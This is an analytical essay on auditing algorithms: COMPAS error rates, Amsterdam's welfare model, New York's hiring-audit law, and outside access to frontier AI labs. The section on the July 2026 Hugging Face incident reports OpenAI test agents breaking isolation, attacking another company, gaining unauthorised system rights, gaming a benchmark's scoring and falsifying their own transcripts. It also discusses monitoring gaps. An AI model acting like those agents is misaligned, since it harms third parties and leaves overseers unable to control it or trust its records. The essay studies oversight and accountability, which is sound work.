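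false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where p is the base rate, PPV is the predictive value and FNR is the missed-case rate.

Suppose software that predicts reoffending has a predictive value of 0.6 and a missed-case rate of 0.35 in each of two groups. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, it identifies 325 of the 500 who will reoffend. These 325 must be 60% of everyone it rates as high risk, so it also wrongly flags about 217 of the other 500, or 43%. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, it identifies 195 of the 300 who will reoffend and wrongly flags 130 of the other 700, or 19%.

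The developer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 43% to match the first group's. The software would then wrongly flag about 303 people in the second group. People rated high-risk in that group would have a 39% chance of reoffending, compared with 60% in the first group, so a judge could no longer read the rating the same way for everyone.

The same arithmetic accounts for most of the gap ProPublica found. If COMPAS's overall predictive value of 61% and missed-case rate of 37% applied to both groups, their different base rates alone would produce false positive rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. A stricter definition of high risk doesn't close the gap. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

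The base rates are uncertain because they measure arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, part of the 12-point difference comes from policing. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important mistake in how ProPublica had compiled its data on reoffending within two years. Barenstein could find it because ProPublica had made the data public.

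More data would not have settled which measure the two sides should use. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that the harm from an error depends on what a court does with the score. If a county held everyone rated higher risk for ten extra days, then among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants would spend about two days longer in jail, on average, than white defendants. If the county used the same scores to offer people help, a false positive would do much less harm. Developers and deployers therefore need to choose a fairness criterion at the design stage, when they decide what the score is for. If they wait for the results, each side can pick the measure that supports its case.

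### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam chose a fairness criterion for its welfare model, Smart Check, before using it on real cases. The model was meant to select welfare applications for investigators to check for mistakes. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so the city decided to limit wrongful investigations. Its criterion was that the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged should be the same in every group.

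Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the investigative newsroom audited the model for a story published in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city promptly provided code and documentation after a public records request in January 2023. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests for the city to run. The city ran them and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics from three datasets, with results from before and after it tried to remove bias.

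These totals show how much the choice of criterion mattered. For the original model, the results by nationality were as follows.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
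| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and worse for Dutch applicants on the last.

Before the launch, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's criterion, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city's staff, by contrast, had been more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, but apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

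The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to everyone else, and it did the opposite among the remaining cases. On the earlier applications, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong, and it made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the original model was already more likely to flag wrongly.

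From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem hardly changed. The city announced in November that it was ending the project.

More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the cut-off score was probably too low for real applications. That would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction, which Lighthouse Reports could not explain either. The model had also replaced the staff's screening completely, so the city couldn't compare the two during the pilot. Leaving a random share of applications to staff would have made that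 comparison possible.

Based on pre-launch tests, the city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing cases. An auditor who had checked this claim against the test data might well have confirmed it.

The arrangement also required trust, because the city could have sent false totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own results. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain.

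### When access is harder to get

Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material in other investigations, including one into Rotterdam's model for ranking about 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. In such cases, an outside audit may be the first test for bias.

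Northpointe told ProPublica the basics of its COMPAS formula, including that scores depended partly on education and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. The reporters could still measure the gap in error rates from the county's records, but they could not change one answer and recalculate a score, or find out which questions contributed most to the gap. In Amsterdam, by contrast, reporters could trace the worse results for full-time parents to the city's attempt to correct the bias by nationality.

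### What New York requires

ProPublica and Lighthouse Reports chose which systems to audit. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, instead requires employers that use certain hiring and promotion software to have it independently audited every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software.

The auditor has to calculate how often the software selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. Suppose the retailer's software selects 300 of 600 men and 180 of 400 women. The rates are 50% and 45%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.9. A ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum and doesn't require an employer to fix or stop using software that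 has a low ratio.

If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss the effect of the employer's cut-off. Suppose half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 140 of them are men, then 14% of men and 6% of women get an interview. The ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the law doesn't require the auditor to calculate it.

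For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Employers may combine their data with data from other employers that use the same software, and readers often could not tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that published the audit. The law also allows test data when there isn't enough real data, and at least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which can't show how the software treats people.

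Missing information was a more common problem, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. If another 100 people had applied to the retailer without giving their sex, and all were women whom the software rejected, the selection rate for women would be 180 out of 500, or 36%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question. The figure was 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

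### Employers that decide they are not covered

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

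The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, software meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A retailer that gives the score 40% of the weight, and experience and qualifications 30% each, needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and gives each factor a third of the weight doesn't, as long as the score never overrules the other factors.

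The employer makes this judgment itself and doesn't have to publish or explain it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer with no published audit might use no such software, or might have an audit it prefers to keep private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

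Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Publishing a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue or attract federal regulators, and a lawyer might consider that riskier than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day. Auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market fell below that level. Results look worse in the later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference arises because the second figure counts audits, each containing many ratios, while the first counts individual ratios.

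### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. But applicants rarely know whether software has ranked them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the result. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about such software from July 2023 to June 2025, the period that the New York State Comptroller reviewed.

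The Comptroller's report of December 2025 called the department's enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

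The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software. It has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. The firm advises companies to list the hiring software they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create an office for complaints about AI. These measures may uncover more violations, but none removes employers' power to decide whether they are covered.

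### Employers, vendors and upstream developers

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to arrange an audit of their hiring software, although most lease that software from a vendor. The city has authority over employers within its borders, but many vendors are based elsewhere. Employers and their auditors therefore have to request data that the law does not require vendors to provide.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. Others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had kept data from them. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on gender, so it assumed that half of its applicants were women. The rules also include little guidance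 on choosing a sample, and an auditor acknowledged that it would be easy to pick rows that gave excellent results.

The same difficulty arises wherever a deployer buys a system it didn't build, and it grows with each further supplier. If an audit of the retailer's hiring finds that women get too few interviews, the cause could be the retailer's cut-off, the vendor's hiring records or the AI company's language model. The retailer could lower its cut-off and interview more women without learning why their scores were low. The vendor might blame the language model, and the retailer's auditor would have no way to check.

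Amsterdam avoided this problem because it had developed its own model and could test it. Broward County could release COMPAS scores, but Northpointe controlled the formula. A buyer in the county's position has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, when it can insist on test results for each version, notice of any changes (including changes to a model the vendor has bought in) and the right to send in an auditor. A small retailer may be unable to get such terms from a large vendor, let alone from the AI company that supplies the vendor's model, which is a good reason for the law to put some of the duty on suppliers. Groves and colleagues recommend that audit laws hold developers accountable as well as employers.

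Suppliers' duties would not replace an audit of the deployer's own records. Deployers also need to know which AI tools they use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York's city government relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, so an auditor may never learn of a tool that an agency leaves out.

### Whether narrow audits help

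Several of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought Local Law 144 had done some good despite its flaws. One saw it as a poor but necessary first attempt. Some of their clients had begun to document their AI systems and discuss them with staff outside the technical teams. Published audits could also serve as evidence in lawsuits. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York to comply with the law, although nobody knows whether its human recruiters treat applicants more fairly.

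A fixed calculation is cheaper than a broad review, and outsiders can compare the results across companies. Gerchick and colleagues could find the low ratios and missing data only because the law required employers to publish numbers. A voluntary audit with a wider scope might have examined the software more thoroughly but remained confidential.

People may mistake a narrow audit result for general approval. When the law took effect, some news reports described it as requiring companies to prove that their software wasn't sexist or racist. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. The required calculations don't cover age or disability, so software that rejected every applicant over 50 could still have perfect impact ratios for sex and race.

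For applicants, the false assurance probably outweighs the benefits at present, because employers decide whether the law covers them and can keep bad results private with little risk. This is a reason to change the law more than to abolish it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public register, keep old audits available and identify the version of the software tested. The city could also require employers that consider themselves exempt to register the software they use and explain why the law doesn't apply. Outsiders could then distinguish between employers with no covered software and those that had hidden their audits.

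## Outside investigations inside AI companies

The companies that develop the most capable AI models usually choose which outsiders to admit, what to show them and what they may publish. That gives them even more control than New York's employers, who decide for themselves whether the city's audit law covers them. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outsiders with confidential access normally work under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. In 2026 OpenAI let several groups work on its premises and describe the terms, so others can begin to judge how much investigators can establish with such access.

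### Grades of access and assurance

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) grade the access companies give outside evaluators. They consider how much of the model evaluators can reach, what the company tells them about it and how much time they have. Their three levels, AL1 to AL3, combine access to the model with information about it.

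| Level | Access to the model | Information about training, safeguards and internal tests | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, which can include some activations | Substantial | A model with much greater abilities than the last |
| AL3 | White-box, including further training | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

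The time evaluators get with a model also varies widely, from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model and correct mistakes in them, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. However, company staff then have to supervise them for longer, and the release may have to wait.

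*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), which the paper describes as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3, auditors would rely even less on trust, and at AAL-4, they could rule out any serious deception by the company.

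The paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as infeasible for now, for both technical and organisational reasons. One technical obstacle is that, to rule out deception, an auditor needs proof that the company has shown every relevant training record, and researchers have tried such proofs mainly on models far smaller than the leading ones. The paper recommends that companies and funders pay for research and trials. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of work and would benefit from more demand for it.

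Good access does not guarantee a high level of assurance, because a company that hands over a model's weights can still choose which logs the auditor sees.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark would score them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way.

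Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They agreed with the company to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour.

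METR had published its own list of questions for such investigations the day before the agreement. The agreement left out three of them: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for repairs.

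OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator rights to one of its internal systems on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face, but it could not say how unusual the attack was because the investigation period excluded this earlier and later activity.

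The evidence consisted mainly of messages and transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators received it in stages.

| Visit | Records available | State of the investigation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; all the entries on the main message board, late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
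| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and messages | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | A nearly complete set for the main message board, and the discovery that agents had falsified some records |

### How the investigators found missing records

OpenAI had selected transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. During their second visit, the investigators tested this selection by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI found six of the 15 in a more detailed search. It then checked about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them, so the original selection had missed most of the activity.

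OpenAI then supplied every transcript from the two models involved that matched a simple search for the message board's name during the week of the attack. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that produced 93 and the likely author of another six. Because only one message had no identified author, they could be 95% confident that agents outside these transcripts had written less than 5% of the messages. This calculation assumes the AI model that traced the messages made no mistakes. The test also could not detect agents that took part in the attack without writing on the main board, and METR found that agents sometimes communicated elsewhere.

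Auditors can use this method wherever two sets of records should match. An auditor of the hiring software could pick random applicants from the retailer's emails and look for their scores in the vendor's logs. If a third of the scores were missing, the auditor would know the logs were incomplete without checking the other applicants.

The investigators still could not use the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. So the investigators could read what the agents had done but could not run experiments, such as giving them solvable tasks to see whether they behaved better. None of the three access levels describes this arrangement well, because METR had raw written reasoning from more than a thousand agents and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers,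 but had no access to the main model.

### Records altered by the agents

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, apparently while testing ways to deceive the benchmark's scoring system. METR found only small and obvious falsifications, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified entries, and METR discovered them only on its third visit. A report based on the first two visits would have treated them as genuine.

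Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that the full set covered slightly more than 90% of what the agents did on the main board. The copy of the board dated from 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control over the system that held the board to alter or delete messages, though METR thinks it unlikely that they changed much.

The falsified entries show a gap in the definition of AAL-4, which concerns deception by the company. OpenAI's staff could have handed over every file honestly, and some would still have been false. Auditors of AI agents therefore need records that the agents cannot access, such as logs on a separate system, and assurance that the company has not changed those records.

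### Analysis by a model that took part

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Reading one million tokens would take a person about 50 hours without a break, so the three investigators could not have read even one long transcript each in the time they had. They gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use of the model and raised the investigators' rate limit tenfold.

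The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One copy omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had deceived Hugging Face. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first copy might have made the agent's behaviour look worse than it was.

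METR says it noticed no deliberate deception by the model but cannot rule it out. This possibility affects some findings more than others. A person can confirm that at least one agent knew the attack was outside its task by reading the passage where the agent admits it. But the finding that agents very rarely tried to avoid detection by humans depends on searches of all the transcripts, and a biased or careless model could have missed evidence. The investigators could have reduced this risk by having another developer's model repeat some of the searches, although OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor's system.

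### Critics of the investigation and METR's defence

Critics called the team too small and the questions too narrow. Some thought METR should have withdrawn, or at least protested publicly, once it knew that the agents had begun setting up message boards before the period it could examine. Others refused to call the investigation independent because OpenAI controlled the evidence, could remove confidential information from the report and will decide whether to invite METR again. These critics wanted something closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes with legal powers to obtain evidence.

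OpenAI also influenced how the report was written. Under the agreement, METR could describe the broad scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not public. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and METR then corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

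METR acknowledges the pressure the critics describe. It depends on good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from admitting investigators after future incidents. It says these concerns affected its judgment while it was drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that it stands by its conclusions on the seven questions. METR also credits OpenAI with inviting it in while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, answering questions openly and supplying more data on request.

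The record of the three visits supports part of this defence. OpenAI's own test confirmed that its first selection was badly incomplete, and the company then supplied a much better one. But METR got that data because OpenAI chose to provide it. On 3 August METR had asked for a broader set, but offered to publish without it if METR could explain the gap. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would take much longer. It provided most of what METR wanted only after the same problem was raised in a second draft.

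The critics are right that METR's investigation of OpenAI was not independent. METR reached its own conclusions, but OpenAI decided which events METR could examine and what evidence it could publish. Withdrawing would have protected METR's reputation, but the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the attack. Publishing was the better choice because METR described these limits in enough detail for readers to discount its findings where necessary.

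### OpenAI's November pilots

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued from the incident that outside evaluators should have the same access as employees. Outside evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before release, but the attack arose much earlier, during OpenAI's internal work. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally and never releases. These risks also depend on how well the company monitors those models, which an outsider with access only to the finished model cannot check.

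Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised something similar on 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes this as a response to Anthropic's pledge to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first pilots in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups have different tasks. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for some of the results.)

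| Group | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests missed | METR sets its priorities within that run; a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring is planned |
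| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | The insides of models during training | Results mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw reasoning. They will also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI must approve the staff and will decide on each request for further access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.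 Transluce states that this access is not comparable to what an employee has.

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Disputes go first to a contact at the company, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may also complain to the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. People with authority over OpenAI can therefore see any information withheld from the public, although they belong to the organisation under examination.

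Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the main model in the July attack. If Transluce found the same behaviour in another internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public. By contrast, METR's agreement allowed it to publish its findings on an unreleased model after OpenAI had removed confidential details.

An unusual rule in Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lets Apollo Research publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it another way. The rule could stop one engineer's mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI keep embarrassing testimony out of the report when no document supports it, which is when testimony matters most. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research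 can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also request the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

### Apollo Research's complaint

Critics soon said the pilots fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as apparently much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily.

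In early December Apollo Research complained that OpenAI had narrowed its assessment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

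According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says the pilot provides models, training records, monitoring information, staff help and computing power. That does not answer the complaint, because OpenAI could provide all of these for only one part of one model's training. In its original description, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promised "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage but did not say who would select them.

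The restriction would make some of the claims Apollo Research is checking harder to verify than others. One claim is that training did not encourage a model to work against its developers, and Apollo Research could learn something about this from a single training run. Another is that models have not attempted to do so during internal use, and checking this requires records from many models and teams. Even if Apollo Research found no attempts in thousands of transcripts from one run, it would know nothing about the rate of attempts elsewhere in the company.

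The employee-level access Anthropic has pledged goes further than the terms Transluce accepted, which let OpenAI decide on each new request. But even employee-level access can be too little. OpenAI's own researchers could not use the main model from the July attack, so an evaluator with an ordinary employee's permissions would have had no more access to it than METR did. Such an evaluator might also face the same redaction rules, since employees normally have no right to publish what they see at work.

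### The case for limiting access

Companies have serious reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. Charnock and colleagues point out that even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and internal design. An evaluator who can train a model further or study its safety filters may learn how to get past them. Some evaluations use versions of a model without the usual refusals, and a malicious evaluator could use such a version to plan a cyberattack. Anyone who stole the weights of a leading model would gain abilities that took the developer years and a lot of money to create, and the developer could not get the copy back.

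Honest evaluators can also cause harm. Those who work for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, because a useful training method is hard to forget. Each additional visitor, laptop and account gives hackers another possible way in. EconoTimes reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are already highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments.

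Privacy is another reason, since internal records may contain conversations that users expected to stay private, and Anthropic restricts even its own engineers' access to such conversations. Safety is also an argument for locking away the main model from the July attack. Experiments on it might have explained its behaviour, but running it again would have risked repeating the attack.

Supervising an outside investigation takes scarce staff time. After an incident, the engineers who understand the records best are also the ones repairing the damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. A company that opened its systems to every applicant would therefore take on a lot of risk for some assessments of little value.

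These arguments justify careful selection of evaluators and strict security, but not every restriction in the pilots. Like Casper and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators test a model's internals without being able to copy the weights. Companies can also give visitors temporary accounts, log everything they do, and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends combining technical, physical and legal protections, and matching them to the attackers a company is likely to face. Some of the technical tools are still slow or awkward to use on large models, so for now companies depend more on supervised rooms and contracts.

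If OpenAI fears that a report will reveal how it trains its models, it can redact those details and still let the evaluators see enough to reach a conclusion. Limiting an assessment to one training run does more damage than redaction because the evaluators cannot consider evidence they never see.

### Who pays and who may publish

An auditor paid by the company it audits may lose future work if it reports bad news. METR and Transluce accepted no fee from OpenAI, but both accepted free computing. For METR this was worth roughly $67,000 a day, which few non-profits could afford. Declining a fee removes one source of pressure, but an unpaid evaluator still needs the company to grant it access again, which is the pressure METR described.

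Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contractor's because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well improve OpenAI's models, but the public should give its assessment of them less weight than one from a group without such commercial ties.

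*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and an official body to oversee the auditors. The paper calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the auditee. Companies could, for example, pay into a common fund from which a public body hires the auditors. This would also make the public body, rather than the company, the auditors' client, but it would help little if the company could still refuse them entry.

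Companies can fairly ask to see a report before publication, since auditors make mistakes and revealing an unrepaired security flaw is dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A fixed delay would be reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about poor supervision, where it mainly protects the company's reputation.

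The right to describe what a company withheld is the most valuable protection in these agreements. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and considers it essential to the pilot. Readers who know that OpenAI refused a request can treat the conclusion with more caution, but they can't tell what the missing evidence would have shown. A company that refuses many requests may also face only some bad publicity.

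Publication also doesn't ensure that a company fixes anything. Most auditors in the 2022 field scan had recommended changes that the auditee never made. OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour in the July incident, but METR could not check such repairs because they lay outside its seven questions. The terms Transluce has published don't require OpenAI to act on its findings. A follow-up assessment, like the one Transluce plans for 2027, could show whether earlier problems remain.

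### What companies have to allow

Much of this access depends on promises. OpenAI presents the November pilots as fulfilling commitments it made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention the stronger pledge of employee-level access made by its chief executive, Altman. OpenAI could therefore meet the accord's terms without keeping Altman's pledge.

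California's SB 53, a frontier AI law enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how much they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks. As enacted, it does not require them to involve any, so a developer that gave an evaluator three days of black-box access could comply by disclosing that arrangement.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further for the companies that sign it. It calls on them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it, but doesn't define what that means in practice. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, a company could sometimes satisfy the code with black-box access and minimal information, especially for a minor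 update. Charnock and colleagues expect the standard to rise as better methods become normal, so what OpenAI and Anthropic agree to in their pilots may influence what regulators later demand of every developer.
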